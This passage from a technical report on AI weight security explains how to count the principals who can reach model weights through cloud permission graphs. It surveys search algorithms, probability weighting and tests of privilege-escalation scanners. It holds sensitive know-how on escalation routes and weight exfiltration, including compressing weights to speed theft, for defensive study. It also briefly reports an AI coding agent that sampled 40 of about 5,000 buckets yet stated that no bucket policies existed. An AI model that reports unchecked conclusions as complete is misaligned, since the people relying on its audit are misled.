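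The usual method is simulation. A program decides by random draw whether each arrow is present, counts who can reach the weights in the resulting graph, and repeats. This works well for estimating an expected count. With 5,000 principals and 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of the average is at most 25 principals, and each repetition needs only one search backwards from the weights.

Simulation estimates rare events poorly. If one person has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the weights, the simulation must run millions of times for that to happen even a few times. *Estimation of Small s-t Reliabilities in Acyclic Networks* (2007) presented a better sampling method for graphs without loops, but left open whether any method could guarantee a good estimate in reasonable time. Feng and Guo (2023) found one for those graphs in *An FPRAS for two terminal reliability in directed acyclic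 graphs*. But permission graphs often have loops, since two administrators may be able to reset each other's passwords. Feng, Fu and Guo (2026) solved the general case in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*. Their algorithm saves partly finished searches that have reached likely nodes and restarts from them many times, instead of starting over for each unlikely node.

Feng and colleagues also found that estimating the probability that *no* route works, to within a given percentage, is at least as hard as a counting problem for which researchers expect no efficient approximation. This matters to defenders if the network is so open that the chance of keeping someone out is tiny.

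For a developer, the inputs are probably a bigger source of error than the algorithm. Nobody knows to within a few percentage points how likely a particular engineer is to approve a fraudulent request. These results also assume that arrows work or fail independently, but one bad configuration file can open hundreds of routes at once. The simulation can still give the right expected count if it includes such shared causes, but not if it draws each arrow separately.

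### Exact answers about a model

The fast algorithms give exact answers about the graph they are given, but they don't check whether it contains every kind of step that works in the company's systems. An analyst who doesn't know that a harmless-sounding Kubernetes permission can let someone run commands inside another job will leave out the arrows for that step, and the count will be too low. Leaving out a rule that blocks a step makes the count too high.

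One missing arrow can change both counts in the small graph. If the analyst overlooks that Dana's login lets Dana run code as the training job, the graph no longer shows a route for Dana or Eli. The count for theft falls from four to two, and the count of those who can act alone falls from three to two. Both then equal the nominal count, so the developer would wrongly conclude that its official list was accurate.

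A tester can check a reported route to the weights by following it, but this method can't show that a person has no route, because that conclusion depends on the analyst having thought of every kind of step. A count of the people who can obtain the weights is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states its counting rule and when it recorded the permissions.

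## Computing the count: a worked example

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights in one storage bucket. The official list includes 12 researchers, who have access through a readers' group, and two machine identities, one for training jobs and one for inference (using the finished model to answer customers). The nominal count is 14.

The company's systems also contain these permissions:

- A backup identity can read the weights, although nobody put it on the list. Three storage administrators can act as the backup identity.
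- Five platform administrators can edit the readers' group. Six help-desk staff can reset those administrators' credentials.
- A build identity, which turns source code into running programs, can run code as the training identity. Forty engineers can change that code, and each of them can do it alone.

No person appears twice. The company is imaginary, but its permissions are of ordinary kinds.

### Copies, keys and edges

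The analyst starts by listing every copy of the weights, because anyone who can read a copy belongs in the count. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, as long as the developer either blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches the network for them. At SL3, RAND expects the copies to be kept in a small number of centrally managed locations, which makes the list much shorter. For each encrypted copy, the analyst also lists its decryption keys and where they are held. The example has a single copy, and the storage service decrypts it for anyone with permission to read it, so there is no separate key to trace.

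A partial list can give a wrong answer, not just a rough one. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to investigate a company's live AWS environment. In one task, Claude Code looked at 40 of roughly 5,000 storage buckets and reported that no bucket policies existed, when 65 buckets had policies granting read access to everyone. Goldberg and colleagues work for Sola Security, which makes a competing product, so their overall comparison deserves some caution, but an analyst who samples the buckets could make the same error.

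Next, the analyst draws the edges and gives each one a type, because similar permissions can have very different effects. Permission to change the build code or edit the membership of the readers' group helps someone get the weights, but read-only access to either doesn't. Read-only access to a file full of passwords, however, helps a great deal.

An edge's type also determines how many steps it adds. Reading the weights and already belonging to a group add none, because the principal already has that access. Acting as another identity, resetting a credential, editing a group and changing code that another identity will run each add one step.

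### Searching backwards from the weights

The program begins at the weights and repeatedly asks who can control or read what it has found so far:

```
queue = [every usable copy of the weights, at 0 steps]
steps = {}

while queue is not empty:
    (node, d) = the entry in queue with the fewest steps
    remove that entry from queue
    if node is not in steps:
        steps[node] = d
        for each edge from p to node:
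            cost = 1 if the edge is a control step, else 0
            if d + cost <= limit:
                add (p, d + cost) to queue

people   = the owners of the personal accounts in steps, each once
machines = the machine identities in steps
```

The program first finds the readers' group and the three machine identities that can read the bucket. The 12 researchers are already in the group, so the count at zero steps is 15, one more than the nominal count because of the forgotten backup identity.

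The three storage administrators can act as the backup identity, the five platform administrators can add themselves to the group, and the build identity can run code as the training identity. They are all one step further back, and the count within one step is 24. The six help-desk staff are one step behind the platform administrators, and the 40 engineers are one step behind the build identity. The count within two steps is 70, five times the nominal count.

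The program processes each node and each edge once, so it runs in linear time. It can keep the queue in order without sorting it by putting entries that add no step at the front and the others at the back. Searching forwards from each principal would give the same answer, but a company with 5,000 principals would need 5,000 searches instead of one.

The search stops at two steps only because nobody in the example has power over the help-desk staff or the engineers. In a real company, somebody can reset their passwords too. *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management* (Kohler, 2022) gives a hypothetical case of how fast a count can grow. Riley, a help-desk worker, created a server that the company later turned into a domain controller, a machine that manages logins for the whole network. Riley still owns the server and so has a route. The rest of the help desk and the system administrators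 have one too, because they can change Riley's password. Riley also ran a script that logged in to every workstation to install software, and an attacker on a workstation may be able to steal the credentials it used, so the route can now start from most of the company.

### Merging accounts into people

The search finds accounts, and one person may have several. Goldberg and colleagues mention the same principal appearing under four identifiers in four systems. The analyst therefore needs a reliable record of who owns each account, and should count each owner once rather than add up the groups. If the six help-desk staff were also among the 40 engineers, adding the groups would still give 66, but the correct count would be 60.

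Since nobody appears twice in the example, the 70 principals are 66 people and four machine identities. It makes sense to report the two groups separately, because an attacker can't bribe a backup program, and the three people who can act as it are already in the count. But the analyst shouldn't drop the machine identities, because an attacker might take over the program through a software flaw without involving any of those people.

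### Approvals by two people

The 40 engineers make up most of the count, so the developer might require a second engineer to approve each change to the build code. An ordinary edge can't represent this rule, because it would show either that every engineer can change the code alone or that no engineer can change it. The graph needs a joint edge, which works only for someone who has several things at once. Encrypted weights need one too, because a thief must have both the file and the key.

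Mathematicians call a graph with joint edges a directed hypergraph. Allamigeon (2011), in *On the complexity of strongly connected components in directed hypergraphs*, defines reachability in such a graph. Every node can reach itself, and it can reach a node at the end of an edge if it can reach every node the edge requires.

This definition complicates a backward search. Allamigeon points out that a route from one node to another may depend on nodes that can't reach the destination on their own. A decryption key, for example, doesn't give anyone the weights without the file. A search that starts from the weights finds people who can reach the file and people who can reach the key, and must then identify those who can reach both.

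The analyst can solve this in two stages. The first is a backward search that treats each joint edge as if any one of its requirements were enough. This gives the same 70 principals as before. Nobody else can contribute to a theft, because anyone who could would have a route under this assumption.

The program then searches forwards from each of the 70, using a method from Gallo, Longo and colleagues (1990), in *Directed Hypergraphs and Applications*. Their method keeps a counter for each edge and follows the edge only when the counter is full:

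```
gained = the accounts of the chosen person or people
for each item in gained, including items added later:
    for each edge that requires this item:
        count[edge] = count[edge] + 1
        if count[edge] == needed[edge]:
            add the edge's target to gained, unless it is there
```

The number needed is one for an ordinary edge and two for an encrypted copy, which requires both the file and the key. The approval rule needs any two of the 40 engineers' accounts, so a single joint edge with a counter can stand for all 780 possible pairs. Each search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, where an edge with many requirements counts for more than an edge with one, so seventy searches are still quick.

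When we start from one engineer, the counter for the approval rule stops at one, so an engineer can no longer act alone. The 26 people who still can are the 12 researchers, three storage administrators, five platform administrators and six help-desk staff. The four machine identities also remain, because the new rule doesn't change what the build identity can do.

To find pairs, the program starts from two people at once. A pair should count only if neither member could obtain the weights alone. Otherwise the count would include the whole company, since any employee could be paired with a researcher who doesn't need the help. All 780 pairs of engineers qualify, so the number of people who could obtain the weights alone or as part of a pair returns to 66.

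Small groups like these cause no difficulty, but the work grows quickly for larger ones. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Bizri and Tripunitara, 2007) showed that directly enforcing a minimum number of cooperating users is intractable in general.

The forward search also finds any one person who controls two accounts, such as a contractor who can reset any engineer's password, because both accounts add to the counter. It misses an engineer who owns two accounts unless the analyst has already merged accounts into people. The analyst must also include anyone who can switch the rule off. If two of the 40 engineers could do that, 28 people could act alone.

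### Applying a cap of 50

RAND suggests a cap of 50 people for direct work with the weights. Whether the example company complies depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | People | Machine identities | Cap of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official list | 12 | 2 | Met |
| Zero steps | 12 | 3 | Met |
| Within one step | 20 | 4 | Met |
| Within two steps | 66 | 4 | Broken |
| Within two steps, with the approval rule, acting alone | 26 | 4 | Met |
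| Within two steps, with the approval rule, alone or in pairs | 66 | 4 | Broken |

The first four rows describe the same company. A developer that wanted to look compliant could count only one step and report 20 people, and every number in its report would be accurate. But the one-step rule is hard to defend, because resetting a password and then editing a group, as a help-desk worker would have to, is hardly more difficult than editing the group directly.

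Either of the last two rows is a more reasonable choice, depending on the threat. If the cap is meant to limit how many people could betray the company on their own, 26 is the right number. If the developer is worried about an outsider who can take over several employees' accounts, 66 is more informative, because the approval rule offers less protection against that attack. A developer could report both.

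RAND's cap of 20 on people who can make copies arguably fits this company better, since anyone who can read an ordinary storage bucket can save the file elsewhere. The company is exactly at that cap if it counts one step, but exceeds it if it counts two, even with the approval rule and without counting pairs.

### Other measures from the same graph

Security teams use several other measures of access. In the table below, R(p) is everything that principal p can reach, including p itself, and W is the weights. All values except coalition size describe the company before it introduces the approval rule.

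| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blast radius of p | Total importance of everything in R(p) | For a help-desk worker, six principals and the weights |
| Exposure of W | Number of principals p with W in R(p), or that number divided by all principals | 70, or 7% in a company with 1,000 principals |
| Distance-limited count | Number of principals whose shortest route to W has at most k steps | 15, 24 and 70 for k = 0, 1 and 2 |
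| Coalition size of a route | Smallest number of people who can reach W together by that route | 2 for the engineers' route, 1 for the others |
| Choke-point value of an edge | Exposure with the edge minus exposure without it | 41 for the build identity's permission over the training identity |
| Probability-weighted count | Sum over all principals of the probability that p can reach W | About 34 if each control step has an independent 50% chance |

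**Blast radius** depends on how much importance the analyst gives to each node. A help-desk worker's blast radius covers the worker, five platform administrators and the weights. An engineer's covers the engineer, two machine identities and the weights. If every item has an importance of 1, the help-desk worker scores 7 and the engineer 4, even though either could steal the weights. If the weights have an importance of 1,000, the scores are 1,006 and 1,003. These scores are more sensible, but they come almost entirely from the importance the analyst chose for the weights.

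**Exposure** is the effective count, or its share of all principals. The share can mislead. If the company with 1,000 principals adds 1,000 unused accounts, its exposure falls from 7% to 3.5% although nobody loses access. Products may also leave some principals out. BloodHound Enterprise counts only principals outside the protected zone that contains the asset, according to SpecterOps's documentation. If that zone held the weights and the 14 principals on the official list, the software would count 56 principals rather than 70.

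**Distance-limited counts** depend on what the analyst calls a step. If the analyst draws "reset the password" and "log in with the new password" as two edges, the help-desk staff are three steps from the weights, and the count within two steps falls from 70 to 64. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty, since an attacker may find three routine logins easier than one closely watched group change. With joint edges, finding the route with the fewest steps becomes NP-hard in general, as *Assembly in Directed Hypergraphs* (2025) notes.

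**Coalition size** is of little use as a single number for the whole company, because it is one wherever any one person can read the weights, which is true of almost any developer. It is more helpful to report how many people can take part at each size, such as 26 alone and 66 alone or in pairs. Even then, the measure treats every pair as equally unlikely to cooperate. Two engineers who are close friends, or whose laptops share a security flaw, provide less protection than two strangers in different offices.

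**Choke points** are edges or nodes that many routes pass through. Deleting the build identity's permission to run code as the training identity would cut off the build identity and all 40 engineers. Removing all 12 researchers from the readers' group would cut off only those 12 people and stop them doing their jobs. So the developer would do better to start with the build system, perhaps by giving it a narrower permission. That would leave 26 people with a route, the same number as under the approval rule, and no pairs of engineers with one.

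Choke-point values are limited because each one measures the effect of deleting a single edge. Suppose the build identity could also run code as the inference identity. Deleting either permission alone would cut off nobody, so each would have a value of zero, even though deleting both would cut off 41 principals.

Researchers have therefore looked for the best set of edges to block in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. This is hard in general, but *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) uses the structure of realistic directories to find optimal sets. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that blocking an edge is costly, partly because defenders may need to do an audit first. That paper counts an edge as blocked if the defender either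 revokes the access or starts monitoring it. Only revoking access should change an effective count, because a monitored engineer can still copy the weights, even if the company finds out afterwards.

### Weighting by probability

*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, by Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) of the security company ColorTokens, proposes a way to estimate how far ransomware could spread between machines that gives more weight to easy routes. An ordinary search treats every connection alike, but an intruder who can log in to a machine remotely is much better placed to reach others from it than one who can only query its database.

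Their method gives each service a probability that an attacker can use it to move on. If a connection offers several services, with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

q = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

The program then fills in a table. The entry P(i, j) is the probability that an attacker who starts at machine i can reach machine j. It begins with the direct connections, which Tyagi and Murugesan treat as certain, and updates every entry in rounds:

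new P(i, j) = 1 − (1 − P(i, j)) × (1 − P(i, 1) q(1, j)) × (1 − P(i, 2) q(2, j)) × …

The product has one factor for each machine the attacker might pass through on the way to j. With n machines, each round takes on the order of n³ operations. The average of all the entries is the blast-radius estimate, the share of the network that an attacker would compromise from a random starting point.

Their formula can count the same route more than once, as it does in their own example. A web server can reach a database only through an application server. The first hop is certain and the second works with a probability of 30%, so after one round of updates the table correctly gives 30%. A second round raises this to 51% and a third to 66%, because the formula combines the old entry with the same route again, as if it were an independent one. These figures would be right for an attacker who could retry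 the last hop each round with an independent 30% chance of success, but Tyagi and Murugesan present the number of rounds as a limit on the length of the route. Simulation avoids the problem, because each trial decides only once whether a given hop works.

Another difficulty, which Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge, is that routes through different machines may not be independent. In the worked example, suppose every control step has a 50% chance of working. A help-desk worker can try any of five platform administrators, and each route works with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the five routes are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. If they all succeed or fail together, the probability is 25%.

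The 15 principals at zero steps add 15 to the expected count, the nine at one step add 4.5, and the 40 engineers add 10. The six help-desk staff add 4.6 if their routes are independent and 1.5 if they are not. The total is therefore about 34 or 31, and the company would find it hard to check which is right. Tyagi and Murugesan suggest using the single most likely route as a lower bound when routes are correlated, which gives 31 here.

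Whether anyone will try to steal the weights is a separate uncertainty. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) studies how a company should divide its services into groups with separate credentials. It multiplies the probability that each principal is compromised by the importance of everything that principal can reach, then adds up the results. If only the weights matter and their importance is 1, the score is the sum of the probabilities for everyone in the effective count.

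With 70 principals and a 0.1% chance of compromise each, the score is the sum of those chances, 7%. If the compromises are independent, the true chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰, or 6.8%. The sum overstates the risk slightly because it counts the theft twice when two principals are compromised. At a 2% chance each, the sum is 140%, which is not a possible probability, and the true chance is 76%.

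The sum can never be too low, no matter how the compromises depend on one another. Taipale and Lainio use it for this reason, but advise recalculating with an explicit model when the probabilities are large or strongly related. Their method takes the probabilities as given, but a developer would have little evidence for choosing 0.1% rather than 2%.

### Weighting by copying capacity

All of these measures treat a route to the weights as something a principal either has or lacks. Output limits make this too simple, because a researcher behind a strict limit can take some of the weights but may need years to take them all. An analyst can instead give each account its copying capacity, the amount of data it can take out per month. If n accounts have a quota of q each and a usable copy has size S, then together they need

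time = S ÷ (n × q)

RAND's 50 accounts, at 1 GB a month each, would need 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 months to move a 1 TB model. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, compressing a copy to four bits per weight would reduce it to 250 GB, which the same accounts could move in five months. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small language model 16-fold with little loss of accuracy after retraining. At that ratio, the 50 accounts could move the 1 TB model in just over five weeks.

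The worked example has no output limits. Over a 1 Gbps connection, a storage administrator acting as the backup identity could copy the full 1 TB in a little over two hours. In under seven minutes, this one person could take as much data as RAND's 50 accounts could take in a month, yet the 50 accounts would rank as the bigger problem by head count.

A person's capacity is the total for all the accounts they can reach, so an administrator who can reset all 50 passwords has a capacity of 50 GB a month.

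A limit on the whole system is therefore safer than a quota for each account. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits (2026)* points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever route they used. RAND describes a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour in total, or about 3.5 GB a year. At that rate, even the 250 GB copy would take about 71 years to extract, however many accounts were used.

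Some administrators may be able to raise the limit or connect a second cable. The analyst therefore has to run the backward search from the settings that control the limit as well as from the weights, and count everyone it finds.

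## Tests of the tools in constructed environments

A count is only as accurate as the permission graph behind it, and in a large company a software tool has to build that graph from thousands of policies. The tool may leave out a step that works or include one that another rule blocks. These errors are hard to measure in real systems because nobody has a complete list of the routes in them, so researchers plant known routes in test environments and check which ones the tools find.

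Most of the tests concern privilege escalation, which means using existing permissions to gain others that nobody meant to give. The target is usually full administrator rights rather than a particular file, but similar steps can lead to model weights.

### Model checking

Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, adapted a method that engineers use to check whether a design can ever reach a faulty state. They describe an AWS organisation with true-or-false variables, such as whether the attacker holds a role's credentials or has rewritten a policy. A formula T defines how each action changes these variables. An attack of k steps exists if some sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ makes this formula true:

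Start(s₀) and T(s₀, s₁) and … and T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and Target(sₖ)

A program called a SAT solver searches for such a sequence. If there is none, the tool adds a step and tries again.

A solver can produce an effective count directly. If the analyst doesn't specify the attacker, the solver picks any principal with a route to the weights. The analyst then excludes that principal and reruns the solver, repeating this until it finds no others. The analyst can also search for coalitions by letting the attacker start with several people's credentials.

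The method is slower than a backward search but doesn't assume monotonicity, meaning that attackers only ever gain permissions. In AWS, an attacker can attach a policy that allows one action and forbids another, so they may have to give up a permission to gain a more useful one. Attackers can also create new roles, which could make the problem undecidable, so Shevrin and Margalit allow only a fixed number of new roles.

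The test used a copy of permission data from a large financial institution, with misconfigurations planted in it. In five accounts with 200 to 700 resources each, the tool found attacks of one to five steps in 4 to 38 seconds on a laptop. It found a two-step attack in 26 seconds when it searched five accounts together, and in 389 seconds when it searched 80. The abstract reports a time of under a minute for tens of accounts, but even the run with ten accounts took 63 seconds.

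These results are better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The planted attacks used steps that were already in the model, so the test could not reveal any steps that Shevrin and Margalit had left out. They acknowledge that the model omits some real steps and allows some false ones. It also ignores conditions it can't interpret, such as a limit on network addresses, which can make a count too high.

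They also let a bank's security team run 141 queries on real pre-production systems, and they report that every route the tool found was correct. Forty-two of the queries found no route within ten steps, but the version they tested cannot rule out longer routes.

### Planted routes in cloud accounts

*IAM Vulnerable*, from the security company Bishop Fox, tests tools on a set of deliberately misconfigured AWS identities. Bishop Fox published the results in September 2021, when the set had 31 routes to administrator rights. PMapper, an open-source tool that draws a graph of which identities can act as which others, found 22 of them. Pacu and Cloudsplaining, which look for permissions that researchers already know to be dangerous, found 21 and 19. AWSPX found 14.

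The tests used the simplest form of each route, and Bishop Fox explains why the tools would do worse in a real company. Cloudsplaining examined one policy at a time, so it would miss someone who got two necessary permissions from different policies. It would also raise a false alarm if a second policy blocked what the first allowed. Pacu and Cloudsplaining ignored limits on which resources a permission covers. None of the four tools automatically handled conditions, such as a rule that a request must come from a certain network address.

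Pacu and Cloudsplaining didn't follow chains either. In Bishop Fox's example, a role can gain administrator rights, and two users, Alice and Bob, can take on that role. A tool that reports only the role finds the dangerous permission but leaves Alice and Bob out of the count.

A test of false alarms needs identities that have no route. Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate*, from the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, created some by repairing the same 31 identities. Its program blocked the dangerous permissions of the 24 identities that PMapper flagged, which left seven with a route. The three tools then scanned all 31 again:

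| | Identities with a route | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the repairs | 31 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Flagged after the repairs | 7 | 0 | 5 | 19 |

Cloudsplaining's total did not change, because it couldn't detect that a new policy had cancelled the old permissions. Fourteen of its 19 findings were now false alarms. PMapper had no false alarms, but that result is partly circular, since Unit 42 used PMapper to decide what to repair. Its total of zero is also wrong. A developer that repairs everything its tool reports will get a count of zero from that tool, however many routes remain that the tool can't recognise.

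### Newer tools and larger tests

In *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) tried to cover every kind of step. For a 2026 version, they and their colleagues reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 templates for how permissions can pass from one identity to another. Their tool applies the templates until no identity gains a new permission. It assumes that permissions only accumulate, which gives it a shorter worst-case running time than model checking.

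The researchers tested TAC on 500 synthetic configurations, the 31 public routes and two configurations from real companies. A language model wrote the synthetic configurations, and the researchers checked each by hand. TAC found a route in all 533 cases, taking less than a second in most and under 40 seconds in the largest. PMapper, Pacu and Cloudsplaining missed 12%, 20% and 26% of the synthetic routes, and all three missed both routes from real companies, which were at least five steps long.

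But every configuration contained a route, so the test could not measure false alarms. Hu and Khurshid argue that all the tools have perfect precision "by construction" because each reports only routes whose steps would work. Unit 42's results contradict this, since they include 14 false alarms from Cloudsplaining. Hu and Khurshid also classify PMapper as unable to detect routes that rely on running code or taking over credentials, although Bishop Fox and Unit 42 both recorded it finding some. TAC's perfect score is therefore encouraging, but someone else needs to test TAC on a set that includes safe configurations.

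A second version of TAC is meant for outside auditors who can't see the whole configuration. The customer discloses some identities and answers questions about their permissions. In simulations on the synthetic set, this version missed 57% of routes with a limit of ten questions and 27% with a limit of 100.

haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) compared five scanners on a live test account. The author wrote one of them, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the 57 routes from its catalogue, so its overall lead, with 53 routes found against 37 for the next best scanner, means little. On the other 32 routes, which came from Bishop Fox's collection, a scanner called Prowler found 31 and cloud-audit 28. Scans took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes.

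The older tools' results vary between tests:

| Test | Routes | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop Fox | 31 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Unit 42 | 31 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Hu and Khurshid, public set | 31 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Hu and Khurshid, synthetic set | 500 | 440 | 400 | 370 |
| haitmg.pl, Bishop Fox routes | 32 | 14 | Not tested | 20 |

Unit 42 and haitmg.pl tested the same version of PMapper on nearly the same routes, but one reported that it found 24 and the other 14. The difference may come from the scoring. The haitmg.pl test matched findings to routes by searching the output for names, which at first credited another scanner, CloudFox, with 36 routes when the correct number was four.

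Prowler's score of 31 out of 32 also overstates how useful it is for counting. It missed one route, a chain of three roles that only PMapper and CloudFox found. Prowler reports dangerous policies rather than the principals who hold them, so an analyst would still have to identify those principals.

All of these tests depend on someone having documented the routes. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogued 65 ways to escalate privileges in AWS and found that the open-source tools it evaluated missed 27 of them, or 42%. The catalogue also lists what each route requires. For example, permission to change a program's code gives an attacker nothing new if the program has no permissions of its own or never runs, so a tool that checks only for that permission will overcount.

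Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) is a closer test of the effective count. It has more than 100 environments, some with long chains and routes between accounts, and most include a script that confirms the route works. In one, a single role has permission to read a storage bucket, but four principals can reach it. Datadog suggests scoring tools by how completely they reconstruct such routes, but published no scores with the release.

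### Synthetic company directories

Much larger test graphs exist for Microsoft's Active Directory. Two programs, DBCreator and Adsimulator, generate the directories of imaginary companies. The largest graph in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) has 137,207 nodes and 1,410,679 edges.

These graphs are large but incomplete. The study kept only three types of edge: administrator rights over a computer, membership of a group, and a user's login session on a computer. A graph limited to these would omit the help-desk staff in the worked example, whose route starts with resetting a credential. *Catch Me if You Can* (2023), which used the same generators to decide where to place decoys, also kept only starting points from which an attacker could reach the top administrator. That makes sense for testing decoys, but it removes the starting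 points without such a route, which are needed to test for false alarms.

The generators also produce a single snapshot, while people log in and out all day. *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) replaced the generated sessions with ones based on authentication records. All three studies treat the resulting graph as correct and test defences on it. They can show whether an algorithm can handle a large company's graph, but not whether a tool would draw that graph correctly.

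### What the cloud providers' analysers follow

Cloud providers know exactly how their own systems decide each request, so their analysers should handle restrictions better than outside tools. AWS's analyser of internal access accounts for organisation-wide restrictions, and AWS says the analysis runs daily.

However, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists only six types of resource for internal access: two kinds of storage bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and DynamoDB database tables and streams. For file systems, disk snapshots and encryption keys, the analyser checks only for external access. It would therefore miss employees' access to a copy of the weights on a training cluster's shared file system.

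Many people may be able to take on one role, so a single entry in the findings could represent 300 engineers. AWS's documentation doesn't mention following chains of roles, changes to code or credential resets. According to AWS, the tool also produces no internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles.

The list can also be too long. If an analyst limits the analysis to one account, the tool may leave out an organisation-wide restriction, according to AWS's *serviceControlPolicyRestriction*. The tool does mark the finding to show that such a restriction exists.

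Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer overview* describes an option in the tool that detects one kind of indirect access, by looking for principals who can impersonate a service account that has access to a resource. The option is off by default and isn't available in the ordinary web console. It checks for six permissions over the service account. DZone's *Detect Transitive Access to Sensitive Google Cloud*, a guide for software developers, lists a seventh, the permission to rewrite the policy that controls the account, which someone could use to give themselves any of the other six.

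Google describes one round of these searches and doesn't mention repeating them for any further service accounts that turn up. If A can impersonate B and B can impersonate C, an analyst who starts from C may have to run a second query to find A.

Policy Analyzer also reads only policies that allow access, so it can list people whom a deny policy blocks. It doesn't check permissions inside Kubernetes, so it would miss an engineer whose route to the weights depends on starting a job there. When it expands a group into individuals, it stops at 1,000 members.

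In the worked example, 70 principals could reach the weights within two steps. AWS's analyser would probably list the 12 researchers and the three machine identities with direct access, 15 in all. Google's would list the same 15 by default. With the impersonation option, it would add the three storage administrators and the build identity if their powers come from the six permissions. That would bring the total to 19, but the list would still omit the platform administrators, the help desk and the 40 engineers.

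### How one wrong edge changes the total

A missing edge removes from the count everyone whose only routes to the weights pass through it, while a false edge adds everyone who can reach its starting point but has no real route to the weights. Errors near the weights are usually the most serious, because more people tend to be able to reach those edges.

If 400 engineers, rather than 40, could change the build code in the worked example, the correct count would be 430 identities, 426 of them people. A tool that doesn't recognise that the build identity can run code as the training identity would miss the build identity and all 400 engineers, and report 29 identities, 26 of them people. If the developer forbids that step, 29 becomes the correct count, but a tool that ignores denials would still report 430. Under a cap of 50 people, either error would give the wrong result on whether the company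 complies. Overlooking one engineer's permission to change the code would change the count by only one.

A tool's detection rate for single steps is therefore a poor guide to the error in a count. The tool is more likely to miss a long route, because it has to recognise every step. If it recognises 77% of the kinds of step, as PMapper did in Unit 42's test, and its failures are independent, it will find about 46% of three-step routes and 27% of five-step routes.

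Using several tools helps most when the analyst merges the edges they find and then searches the combined graph. For example, one tool may detect that engineers can change the build code, and another that the build identity can run code as the training identity. Neither tool alone would find the engineers' route to the weights, so merging the tools' lists of people would still leave the engineers out. Merging edges also brings in each tool's false edges, so the edges that add the most people are worth checking by hand.

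Missing edges are harder to check because they don't appear in the graph. A developer could follow Shevrin and Margalit's method and plant routes, including some close to the weights, in a copy of its own permission data. Somebody other than the tool's maker should choose the routes and include some that a rule blocks, so that the test can reveal both usable routes the tool misses and blocked routes it reports as usable.

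## Measurements in working organisations

Researchers choose how many routes to include in a test environment they build, so counting the routes that exist in practice requires drawing the graph of a working organisation. Few people have published results from doing this, and much of what they have published measures something other than how many principals can reach a particular asset.

### Heat-ray

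*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) analysed the permissions of one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The researchers worked at Microsoft and did not name the organisation.

The concern was a type of attack called an identity snowball attack. The organisation used Kerberos, a login system that lets people enter a password once and then use many machines. After someone logs in, their computer stores a ticket that it uses to make requests on their behalf. The attack works even when Kerberos behaves as designed, because an attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket too. If the person has administrator rights on ten other machines, the attacker can take over all ten, collect the tickets of whoever is logged in there, and repeat the process.

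The researchers' graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million edges. Edges ran from each machine to the accounts that had logged in to it, from each account to its groups, and from each account or group to the machines it administered. The login data covered eight and a half days in March 2007.

Dunagan and colleagues assumed that every login would happen again, which may exaggerate the danger. They also tested the opposite assumption, that tickets disappear immediately after each login and no login recurs. An attacker starting from 100 random machines could still take over more than 700 machines within a day in the median case, and more than 1,000 within four days.

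Heat-ray is a program that suggests which edges to delete. It looks for a sparsest cut, meaning a set of edges that is cheap to delete and separates many pairs of machines. Roughly speaking, it tries to minimise this ratio:

cost of the deleted edges ÷ number of pairs of machines separated

Suppose a network has 1,000 machines, and two sets of ten edges are equally hard to delete. Deleting one set isolates a single machine, which separates 999 pairs. Deleting the other splits the network in half, which separates 250,000 pairs, so it is a much better choice. Finding the best cut exactly is NP-hard, so Heat-ray uses an approximation. It traces the shortest routes from a sample of up to 1,000 nodes, counts how many cross each edge, and uses that count as the benefit of deleting the edge.

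The cost is harder to work out, because a program can't easily determine whether somebody needs a permission for their job. Heat-ray gives every edge the same cost at first and shows an administrator 900 suggested deletions. It then estimates each edge's cost from 12 features, such as how many accounts and groups point to the node where the edge starts. It adjusts the formula so that the cost tends to be below the benefit for deletions the administrator accepted, and above it for those the administrator rejected. It applies the new formula to every edge and produces another 900 suggestions.

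After ten rounds, Heat-ray had suggested 9,000 changes. The researchers accepted 1,745, using guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators for choosing changes that would let people keep doing their jobs. To measure the effect, they repeatedly picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to, and counted how many an attacker could start from to reach more than 1,000 others. They also tested some simple rules of thumb.

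| Changes applied to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that could reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Let the most powerful accounts log in to only one machine each | 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 large, powerful groups | 503 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
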